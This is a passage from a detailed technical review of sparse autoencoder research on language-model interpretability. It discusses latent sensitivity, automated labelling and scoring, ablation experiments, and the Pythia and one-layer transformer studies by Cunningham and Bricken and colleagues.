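To find cases where a latent fails to fire on relevant text, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to four concepts. For each concept, Templeton and colleagues had highlighted a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to test. For the other three concepts, brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, the highlighted latents did not fire at all on most snippets rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance. For example, the brain science latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about the growth of axons in the central nervous system.

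Other latents often fired where the highlighted ones did not. One, for example, tends to fire very close to the word "brain". Several latents may therefore share a concept, so one latent's sensitivity doesn't show how well the whole dictionary captures that concept. But Anthropic could not account for all the clear instances even with a combination of interpretable latents.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test latents without having to name a concept. They collect 15 short passages on which a latent fires, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar passages, and count how many of the new ones activate the latent. They tested an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer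 of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed passages that had failed to activate a latent with real activating examples and passages written for other latents, and had people judge them without knowing which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real activating text indistinguishable from the examples, so the low scores seem to result from the latents rather than from poor imitation.

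Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline also appeared in all seven kinds of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested, including top-k. Autoencoders with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity, and plain ReLU autoencoders, the type used in the founding studies, were among the least sensitive.

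These averages look far better than Anthropic's results, mainly because the tests differ. Tian and colleagues imitated passages of about 20 tokens, whereas Anthropic searched for anything that fits a broad name. A latent can fire reliably on close variants of its own examples and still miss most of the concept it is named after. Tian and colleagues also excluded 79% of the latents they sampled from the million-latent dictionary, because they fired too rarely or needed more context than a short passage provides. Their figures therefore apply to common latents with simple triggers.

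### How a label is written and scored

No one can read examples for millions of latents, so language models do most of the labelling. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the method at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it as follows:

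1. Run the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires.
2. For one latent, select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires, and mark the tokens and the strengths.
3. Ask another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, what the passages have in common. The answer is the label.
4. Give a model the label and a set of new passages, ask it to predict where the latent fires, and compare the predictions with the truth.

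One latent fired on phrases such as "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

There are several ways to do the last step. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the model predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are already marked, and the model classifies the marking as correct or incorrect. Detection and fuzzing each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. A label that names the right word but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. When people rated 81 of the labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation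 and 0.59 with detection.

If the labelling model is shown only the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, a latent that responds to several things can seem to respond to just one. For instance, Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens on which Bricken's Arabic script latent fires strongly, but only 25% of those on which it barely fires. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the top examples are concise and rarely apply to texts on which the latent doesn't fire, but often fail to predict its weaker firings. Scoring the labels only on top examples hides this fault. Labels based on examples from the whole range of firing strengths risk being too broad to be very informative.

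Strong firings arguably deserve more weight, because a latent's contribution to the reconstruction is proportional to how strongly it fires. Bricken and colleagues point out that in their one-layer model, its effect on the output is also proportional, apart from a rescaling step. They acknowledge that the argument is only heuristic for deeper models.

The scores are also a weak measure of sensitivity. The passages in a scoring set where the latent is inactive are usually a random sample, which in the neuroscience example would almost never include a neuroscience text that the latent missed. The label "neuroscience" could therefore get a nearly perfect detection score even if the latent misses nine in ten neuroscience texts.

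An accurate label may still fit many other latents. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 latents from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B that a researcher had labelled by hand. They had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. Identifying one latent among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied 6.65 on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely latents.

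Detection can't reveal this problem because it tests a label against one latent at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. For each latent, one finds neighbours that fire on similar texts, then picks one text on which only the first latent fires and one on which only a neighbour fires. A model is given the first latent's label and has to choose the text on which that latent fires. If "plural nouns" is equally true of both latents, the model will be right about half the time. McCann has not yet run this test on a dictionary.

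The figure of 101 probably overstates how often latents share a label. The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which tested its method on subject-verb agreement, so plural nouns were bound to be common. The 101 latents are also spread over 18 locations in two models. Each location has its own autoencoder, and a property that persists from layer to layer should get a latent in each. This doesn't explain every shared label, though, because ten latents at a single location are labelled "she" and nine at a single location are labelled "he". Anthropic's researchers similarly report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their publication site, that dictionaries contain clusters of latents that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts.

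### Changing a latent

The second claim, about effects, requires an intervention. If latent i has strength zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, a researcher can clamp it to a chosen value c by changing the hidden state to

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

and letting the rest of the model run. Ablation is the case c = 0, which simply removes the latent's contribution. Everything else in the hidden state stays the same, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so any change in the output comes from this one edit.

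The result is informative because training the dictionary uses only hidden states, never the model's output. Hidden states partly reflect patterns in the text, so a latent could in principle pick up a pattern that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues argue that if a latent fires on Arabic, and clamping it to a high value makes the model produce Arabic, the match between input and output must reflect the model and not only the text.

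Liu and Deng tested 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ablated each one on the text that activated it most strongly and measured the change in the logit of the token most aligned with its decoder direction. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic latent of matched size that fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and at most 0.13 for non-semantic ones. A change of 0.8 in a logit multiplies or divides the token's odds by about 2.2. Some effect was expected because each token was chosen for its alignment with the decoder direction, so the experiment mainly shows that later layers do not cancel that effect.

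Other latents affect the output less directly. In an attention block, each token has a query vector, which the model compares with the key vectors of earlier tokens to decide how much information to take from each. Liu and Deng used the weights to find latents whose decoder directions should strongly affect these comparisons in the next layer. Ablating the latents that act on queries changed the attention pattern more than ablating matched latents did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161. For latents that act on keys, the factor was 9 to 37. In Gemma 2, latents that failed the token test tended to play a larger part in attention than those that passed it. A latent may therefore have a specific function even if no list of words describes it.

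Paulo and colleagues found related latents that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts on which it fires have no simple pattern, and its detection score is 0.6, not much better than guessing. To score such latents, they generate text with and without intervening on the latent, then measure how much the altered text raises the probability a model assigns to the latent's label. Across latents, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

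Clamping can also exaggerate a latent's importance. A strong enough push in almost any direction makes the output repetitive, and repetitive output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that noticeable results often require strengths the latent would not usually reach, and that steering often makes the model produce nonsense. Ablation stays closer to normal operation, but removing one latent may change very little if several share a concept.

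A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one concept, typically using a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and a cut-off. If it works on new examples, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. A probe can also take latents as its input. With only one latent, it reduces to a cut-off on that latent's strength, and researchers can use the labelled examples to measure both specificity and sensitivity. If a probe on the hidden state succeeds where one on the latents fails, the dictionary has not preserved the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

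### From effects to units, and from units to everything

A latent can pass all these tests without being a unit that the model computes with. The merged direction from the previous section, m = (3d₁ + d₂)/√7, is an example. Suppose a dictionary contains m, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and k = 1. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, latent 1 has activation 1 and the merged latent has 0.94, so latent 1 is selected. When features 1 and 2 are present in the ratio three to one, the merged latent is selected. The merged latent therefore fires reliably in a describable context, the combination of the two features. Ablating it removes the effects of both features, as expected from its label. Yet the model's later layers may respond to features 1 and 2 separately and not use the combination.

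To rule out that a direction is only a combination of separate parts, a researcher would have to show that the model treats it as a whole. One test is to vary the suspected parts separately and see whether each has its own effect. Tracing which later weights respond to the direction also helps. If a latent reflects a real unit, it should also tend to reappear when the dictionary is retrained from a different random starting point, since a direction that depends on the starting point is a poor candidate for a part of the model.

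Coverage is even harder to establish. A high loss recovered would not be enough, because it includes the contribution of latents that nobody understands. Bricken and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which replaces each latent's real strength with the strength a language model predicts from its label. This would measure how much of the layer people can explain. They estimated that a straightforward version would cost $12,500 to $25,000, at 2023 prices, for a dictionary of 100,000 latents and a single text of 4,096 tokens.

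Anthropic's updates give a reason to think that current dictionaries miss many features. An autoencoder that found 13 million features in Claude had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also give information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places. This suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them so rare that an autoencoder might never learn them. The estimate assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each place, but it could represent some places as combinations of more general features.

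### Real components or a convenient description

Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They remain agnostic, but think that finding similar latents in two separately trained models suggests features exist beyond any one model.

On the realist reading, a model has a definite set of features, and a good dictionary recovers them. Latents that split, merge or miss cases are then measurement errors, which better training might correct. On the descriptive reading, a dictionary is a summary people make for their own purposes, and two quite different summaries of the same model might be equally good. Ablation results are compatible with both readings, because a useful description can also predict what an intervention will do.

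Two problems make the realist reading hard to establish. The first is faithfulness. A shorter list of features reconstructs a state less accurately, so the most readable account may be the least accurate. The second is uniqueness. Several dictionaries may reconstruct the states perfectly with the same k. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in the plane can reconstruct every state exactly with k = 2, because every state lies between two of them. This remains true if all three are rotated by the same angle, whatever that angle is. The example exaggerates the problem because k equals the number of dimensions. In larger spaces, some conditions guarantee a unique dictionary, but real hidden states are unlikely to meet them.

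Grindrod, a philosopher of language, considers what latents imply about meaning. Language models place words with similar meanings close together, which suggests holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to one another. Because sparse autoencoders rebuild a word's vector by adding up latents, they seem to support a rival view, that meanings are built from basic parts. On this view, "king" might consist of masculine, royal and leader.

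Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild something from pieces doesn't show that the pieces are meaningful. In Grindrod's analogy, each English word is printed on its own sheet of paper, and every sheet is cut into ten vertical strips. Many of the strips are interchangeable, so many words can be rebuilt from a shared set, but the strips are not parts of the words' meanings.

The latents also don't look like basic parts of meaning. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using Bricken's dictionary. Four latents contribute noticeably, but by far the strongest responds to forms of "grow", leaving little of the meaning to the other three. A random sample from Gemma 2 includes latents for air conditioning systems and for the keyword "namespace" in code. Larger dictionaries have even more specific latents, and the largest have more latents than the language model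 has tokens. Grindrod concludes that latents are meaningful units on the same level as words and fit into the same network of similarities.

This is a strong argument against treating latents as atoms of word meaning, but a weaker one against treating them as real components of the model. Many latents have describable contexts and predictable effects, which strips of paper lack. A latent for "namespace" would be a poor atom of meaning, but a model that writes code might well compute with it.

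Grindrod's alternative also depends on something close to realism. Between any two directions in the hidden space there is a third, so a network that included every direction would have infinitely many nodes. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That may well be right, but it assumes that only some directions are features, which is in dispute on the descriptive reading.

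## Cunningham and colleagues: features in the Pythia models (2023)

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge could not say in 2022 whether their method worked on a real language model. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, reported that it did. Their main evidence was that latents got better automated interpretability scores than directions from older methods, and that changing a few latents was enough to redirect a specific prediction. They published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 with Robert Huben as first author, so some later papers cite it as Huben et al.

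### The autoencoder

The group mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. Their autoencoder is the ReLU design described earlier, without the bias b and with the decoder matrix fixed as the transpose of the encoder matrix. Each latent's encoder row is therefore also its decoder direction, scaled to length one. Sharing the weights halves the memory needed, and the group expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be much the same anyway.

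In the main comparison, the L1 penalty had a weight of 0.00086, and the dictionary had twice as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions, which gives 1,024 latents for Pythia-70M. A typical training run used 5 to 50 million hidden states and took less than an hour on one GPU.

Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction got worse smoothly as they raised the penalty, with no bend in the curve. If hidden states had one natural set of parts, one might expect a bend at the point where additional active latents began to add little. They took its absence as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, but thought many more experiments would be needed to confirm this.

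### Scores against four baselines

For the interpretability test, the group scored labels by simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote each label from five passages on which the latent fired strongly, and GPT-3.5 made the predictions on ten others, five with strong firings and five chosen at random. These are the first five latents in the dictionary for layer 1, in an order that has no significance:

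| Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31, so a typical label predicted some of the variation in a latent's firing but left most of it unexplained. The label about actions had no predictive value. The label with the best score lists a digit, names and assorted nouns, which suggests a polysemantic latent. A label can score high by listing several unrelated things, because the score measures how well the label predicts the firing.

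The group scored 150 latents and compared them with 150 directions from each of four alternatives. Two were simple controls, the default basis (the individual coordinates of the residual stream) and random directions. The other two were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data are as far as possible from a normal distribution. ICA is a natural comparison because a feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong has a heavy-tailed distribution, whereas interference from many other features adds up to a nearly normal one.

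In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored far above all four baselines, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA had caught up, and in layer 5, the last, the latents were barely ahead of the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, but they also suspect that the scoring underrates later latents. Later features build on earlier ones and may be more complicated, and many are easier to describe by the tokens they promote than by the text that triggers them. GPT-4 received only the triggering text, and it sometimes missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token. Liu and Deng's later finding that late latents in Llama mostly promote output tokens makes the scoring explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that better scoring would have restored the advantage.

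### How fair was the comparison?

Scoring strongly activating and random passages together can give misleading results. Cunningham had found this problem in an earlier post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), where latents in layer 2 scored no higher than the default basis. Some coordinates of the default basis stay high throughout any passage full of numbers. A scorer given the label "numeric values, sequences, and lists" can tell such a passage from a random one and get a good correlation, even if the label doesn't help predict any variation within the passage. When Cunningham scored the two kinds of passage separately, the latents scored higher than the default basis on both.

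The paper kept the mixture for its main score because ten random passages contain only 640 tokens and would rarely include a strong activation. With random passages alone, all scores were much lower, but the latents still beat the baselines, especially in early layers.

Latents also have an advantage over PCA and ICA directions because their biases are almost always negative in practice. A negative bias keeps a latent inactive unless the hidden state has a large enough component along its direction, which removes a lot of noise, whereas a PCA direction is active on every token. To check whether this explained the result, the group applied a top-k rule to PCA and ICA that allowed only K directions to be active on each token, where K was the average number of active latents in a comparable dictionary. The rule closed at most a small fraction of the gap. Selecting the top k is evidently not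 enough to make a direction easy to describe, and the learned directions themselves matter.

The ICA baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The group used a slow standard implementation and fitted it on about 4 million residual-stream states. One member estimated in the comments on their companion post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023), that the autoencoders were trained on 10 to 50 times as much data.

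*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) argues that ICA has looked worse than it is because standard implementations work poorly on language-model states. On a million raw states from GPT-2 small, ICA met the usual convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. When Liu and Han scaled every state to the same length and counted a fit as converged once 95% of its components had settled, ICA converged in 10. They labelled 150 random components from three models by hand and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 on specially written prompts and rejected none.

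Liu and Han did not repeat the Pythia experiment or hand-label autoencoder latents in the same way, so there is no comparable figure for the 127 out of 150. Still, I would not put much weight on the margin over ICA in the early layers. The margins over PCA and random directions are unaffected.

ICA can find no more directions than the space has dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues also found that autoencoders with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed less. High scores therefore don't require more latents than dimensions.

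### Swapping one name for another

The second main experiment used indirect object identification, a task that researchers had already studied in detail in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a prompt such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues paired this prompt with a target prompt that was identical except that "Vanessa" replaced "Bob". They tried to make the model respond to the first prompt as it would to the target while changing as few latents as possible.

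They ran Pythia-410M on the target sentence and saved its predictions and the strength of every latent at layer 11. Then they ran it on the original sentence up to the same layer and, at each token, replaced the hidden state x with

x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

where zⱼ is the strength of latent j in the original sentence, z̄ⱼ its strength in the target, and the sum covers only a chosen set F of latents. This is the clamping formula from the previous section, applied to several latents at once, with the target sentence supplying the values. The remaining layers ran as usual. The group measured the distance between the resulting predictions and the target's by their KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

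To choose F, they ranked the latents with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm that tests how much each part of a network affects a given output. They averaged the effects over 50 examples and took the first few latents as F. They ranked the PCA components separately in the same way, so each method used its own best order.

Getting equally close to the target took fewer changes to latents than to PCA components, which suggests that the latents give a finer decomposition. For example, suppose the two hidden states differ only in that one contains a "Bob" direction and the other a "Vanessa" direction. If the dictionary has a latent for each name, two changes are enough. Nothing in PCA aligns a component with either name, so the difference is spread over many of its 1,024 components. If the difference pointed in a random direction relative to them, even the best ten would reproduce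 only about 8% of its squared length.

An edit may need few changes only because each change is crude. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) note in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, an autoencoder with a separate latent for every complete sentence could always reach the target by swapping one latent for another, but it would not have separated the name from the rest of the sentence. The size of the edit therefore matters too, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their edits were also smaller than PCA's for the same effect. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had neither advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

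PCA did better in one respect. Changing all its components turns the original state into exactly the target state, and the divergence falls to zero. Changing every latent does not, because each state also contains a reconstruction error that no latent represents. If e is the error on the original state and ē the error on the target, the fully patched state is

x′ = x̄ + e − ē

where x̄ is the target state. Sparser dictionaries allowed more precise edits but had larger errors, so they could not get as close to the target however many latents the group changed.

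PCA is also a modest baseline. Makelov and colleagues used a stronger one on the same task in GPT-2 small: supervised features built using the names in the sentences. For example, their feature for "Mary" as the indirect object is the average activation over sentences where Mary has that role, minus the overall average. When they allowed one latent to be removed and another added, autoencoders with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the supervised features, while top-k autoencoders with k = 3 were competitive with them. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, had also found that top-k autoencoders almost matched the supervised features.

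This is encouraging for the top-k method, with the large caveat that these autoencoders were trained on sentences from the task itself. Makelov and colleagues' L1 autoencoders did even worse when trained on general web text than when trained on the task. Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionaries on general text with no emphasis on the task, which makes the dictionaries' advantage over PCA more impressive.

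### An apostrophe and a closing parenthesis

Cunningham and colleagues also examined a few latents by hand. Latent 556 in one of the dictionaries fires mostly on apostrophes. Its strong activations are almost only on apostrophes, while its weaker ones include other punctuation. Ablating it lowers the model's score for "s" more than for any other next token, which is consistent with the model using the latent to complete possessives and words like "let's".

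Latent 556 doesn't fire on all apostrophes. A second latent fires on those in "I'll" and "they'll", a third on those in "don't" and "wouldn't", and another on those in names such as O'Brien. "Apostrophe" is therefore too broad a label for latent 556, and a description that included the likely next letter would fit better. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked for the coordinate of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes made up a large share of that coordinate's highest values but very little of its middle and lower range.

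The group chose these latents because they fired most on an apostrophe in a test sentence, so they are examples of what a dictionary can contain, not a representative sample. The group also reported latents for whole contexts, such as medical or German text, which shows that the method finds more than latents for individual tokens.

The closing-parenthesis example links latents across layers. The group started from a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M whose decoder direction most strongly promotes various forms of the closing parenthesis. They took 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum, ablated each latent of the previous layer in turn, and recorded how much the target latent's activation fell. They then did the same for the most influential latents, working back through the layers. The result is a tree of reasons to expect a closing parenthesis, such as a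 date or an acronym inside the brackets. Many latents in neighbouring layers had similar labels and directions, as expected when the residual stream carries information forward.

This latent comes from the layer where the automated scores showed almost no advantage, so it supports the suspicion that the scores miss some meaningful late latents. But the tree is one chosen example, and ablating latents one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to find such connections from the weights alone. They passed a layer 4 direction through the next MLP and looked for a matching latent in layer 5, but found nothing meaningful.

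### What the reconstructions leave out

The group measured the missing information by its effect on perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. When the group replaced the hidden states of a single layer of Pythia-70M (layer 2) with their reconstructions, perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text, rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47.

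The method also worked poorly on MLPs. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP had neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret, so there could be fewer usable latents than neurons. The early layers were the only ones where most latents stayed active.

The group concluded in the companion post that they had not found all the features. In preliminary work on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, with about 60 latents active per token, they reduced the rise in perplexity to 2.6 by also training the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. This makes the reconstruction more useful to the model, but the dictionary is no longer learned from hidden states alone, so a latent's effect on the output is a less independent check. They thought better training might close the remaining gap, or that some features might not be linear directions, in which case no dictionary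 of this kind would capture them. They also worried that every thousand additional latents might only halve the remaining error, so that no finite dictionary would be complete.

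## Bricken and colleagues: features in a one-layer transformer (2023)

Cunningham and colleagues had the most trouble with MLPs. Soon afterwards, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study focused solely on an MLP. They used a much smaller model and trained each dictionary on at least 160 times as much data. They also included a control that the Pythia study lacked, a copy of the model with shuffled weights.

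### One layer, 512 neurons

The model has one attention block followed by one MLP with 512 ReLU neurons. The group trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, then trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point. They trained each dictionary on about 8 billion vectors of MLP activations, each containing the 512 neurons' values for one token. The dictionaries range from 512 to 131,072 latents, but most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

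The autoencoder is the ReLU design with an L1 penalty. Its encoder and decoder have separate weights, whereas Cunningham's group used shared weights. Bricken and colleagues found that when two latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder rows pointed further apart, which helps stop each latent from firing in the other's contexts. Four times early in training, they reset all dead latents, meaning those that had not fired recently. They gave each one a new direction copied from a training vector, favoring vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

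Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because a small model probably has fewer features, so a dictionary they had the compute to train might cover most of them. A small model also takes little compute per training step, so they could train it for a very long time, which they thought might produce cleaner representations. The main reason was that only a rescaling step and the unembedding matrix come after the MLP. Each latent therefore has a nearly linear effect on the logits, and they could estimate that effect directly from the weights.

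This simplicity also limits how far the results generalise. If everything after the MLP is nearly linear, training strongly favours storing information as linear directions, and it may favour this less in a deeper model. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite the work by Cunningham's group on deeper models as grounds for confidence. A one-layer model also can't contain anything like Cunningham's tree of latents for the closing parenthesis, because it has no later layer for a latent to act on.

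Using MLP activations also has a drawback. The 512 neurons write to a residual stream of only 128 dimensions, so at least 384 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the model's output. The autoencoder still has to reconstruct them because its loss gives every dimension the same weight.

The group never found a single number that reliably separates good dictionaries from bad ones. For example, a measure based on total information sometimes gave better scores to dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token. They judged dictionaries by several signals, including the reconstruction error, how often latents fired, and whether the latents looked interpretable. The latents' later good ratings are less surprising because the group developed the method partly by looking for interpretable latents.

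### The Arabic script latent

Bricken and colleagues examined four latents in detail, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing arbitrary data using 64 ordinary characters. They wanted to show that each latent fires almost only in its context, fires on most instances of that context, and has a matching effect on the output. They also wanted to show that it isn't simply a neuron, and that the second model has a similar latent. They describe these four as cherry-picked, because a simple program can recognise each context, which isn't possible for, say, text about fantasy games.

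For Arabic, the program relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character and keeps Arabic characters in known blocks. For a string s, it estimates

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which is positive when s is more probable in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. By this test, Arabic makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, an increase of more than 600 times. As mentioned earlier, the share depends on how strongly the latent fires. It is 98% when the activation is above 5 and 25% when the latent is barely active.

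Some of the weak activations on other text may be errors in the test, which doesn't count spaces and punctuation within Arabic text as Arabic. A latent's strength may also reflect the model's confidence that the feature is present, in which case some weak activations should be mistakes. Finally, the dictionary may be too small, so that features without their own latent appear as weak activations of many other latents.

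The latent does not fire on all Arabic text. Over 40 million tokens, its activation strength had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic latent fired on exactly those five. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the second, while another fires on the first. Other latents explain these gaps, whereas many of the gaps that Anthropic later found in Claude 3 Sonnet have no explanation.

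To test the latent's effects, the group first multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output weights, which estimates how much the latent raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The estimated effect was near zero for most tokens, but a small, separate cluster of strongly promoted tokens consisted of Arabic characters and parts of them. When the group then ablated the latent on real text, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts.

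Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and clamped the latent to the highest value they had observed. The model continued in Arabic. The latent reaches this value on real text, so the result doesn't depend on an unnaturally high activation, although the latent would not normally be active on a list of numbers.

No single neuron responds to Arabic script as the latent does. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among the 20 texts that activated it most, and only in one of those texts. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The latent's decoder direction is spread over many neurons. At least 27 have weights of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would probably never notice that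 it represents Arabic script.

To look for a counterpart, the group trained a dictionary of the same size on the second model and searched for the latent whose activity was most similar on the same text. They did this for all four latents:

| Latent | Correlation with the program's score | Correlation with the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
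| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low at least partly because the program also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, and the dictionary has a separate latent for those. For DNA, most of the disagreements the group inspected were real sequences that the program had missed because they contained spaces or other extra characters.

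### The same latents in a second model

Across the whole dictionary, the median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. The comparison slightly favours the latents, since each had thousands of possible matches and each neuron had only 512, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Latents that fire on the same text don't always have similar effects on the logits. The two Arabic latents have a correlation of 0.91 in their activity but only 0.23 in their effects across all tokens. Both strongly promote Arabic tokens. Their small effects on other tokens look like noise, but there are so many of these tokens that they dominate the correlation. The MLP has to influence thousands of logits through 128 dimensions, so a latent can't raise a few of them without slightly changing many others.

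The most extreme case is a pair of latents that respond to an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations and predict the full stop that follows it. Their activity has a correlation of 0.98, but their effects are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token that both promote strongly. For a fairer comparison, Bricken and colleagues multiplied each latent's strength by its effect on the token that actually came next. Pairs with similar activity were usually similar by this measure too.

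The group calls this recurrence "universality" and says comparing two models with the same design and training data is the weakest possible test of it. They found looser parallels in other work, including neurons for base64 and hexadecimal text in an earlier Anthropic model with a different activation function. But they found no clear equivalent of the emotion neurons that other researchers reported in a model trained on images and text.

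*Open source replication and commentary*, by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, shows why recurrence can be misleading. Nanda trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found many interpretable latents. But more than half of the autoencoder's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, and Nanda could not work out what it meant. When Nanda trained an autoencoder that was not allowed to use this direction, the rare latents clustered around a new one.

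Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar group of very rare latents and considered it an artefact of training the autoencoder. Nanda also suspects an artefact, but one that reflects some odd property of transformers, because otherwise it is hard to explain why the direction recurs. In either case, a direction can recur without representing anything a person can name. Later studies ran a separate test of recurrence by retraining an autoencoder on the same model.

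### How interpretable is a typical latent?

The four latents were cherry-picked, so they are weak evidence about the other 4,092. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens and 292 fired on less than one token in a million. The group left both sets out of the ratings, so the results below cover only the remaining 3,636, or 89% of the dictionary.

Adam Jermyn, a member of the group, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The group divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. Jermyn formed an interpretation and then scored individual intervals against it. He could award up to 3 points for confidence, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted the interpretation, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

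Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what the typical neuron represented. The gap is far too large to be explained by the rater's taste. The score of 12 is less certain, because it depends on a single rater who was also an author. Blinding also may not have been fully effective, since neurons tend to be active much more often than latents and on more varied text.

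The group then had Anthropic's model Claude label every latent and predict how strongly it would activate on new text. They scored the predictions by rank correlation and took half the test passages from across the latent's range of activation strengths. This test is harder than the one Cunningham's group used, where a label can score well if it only distinguishes text that strongly activates the latent from random text. Latents again scored significantly higher than neurons.

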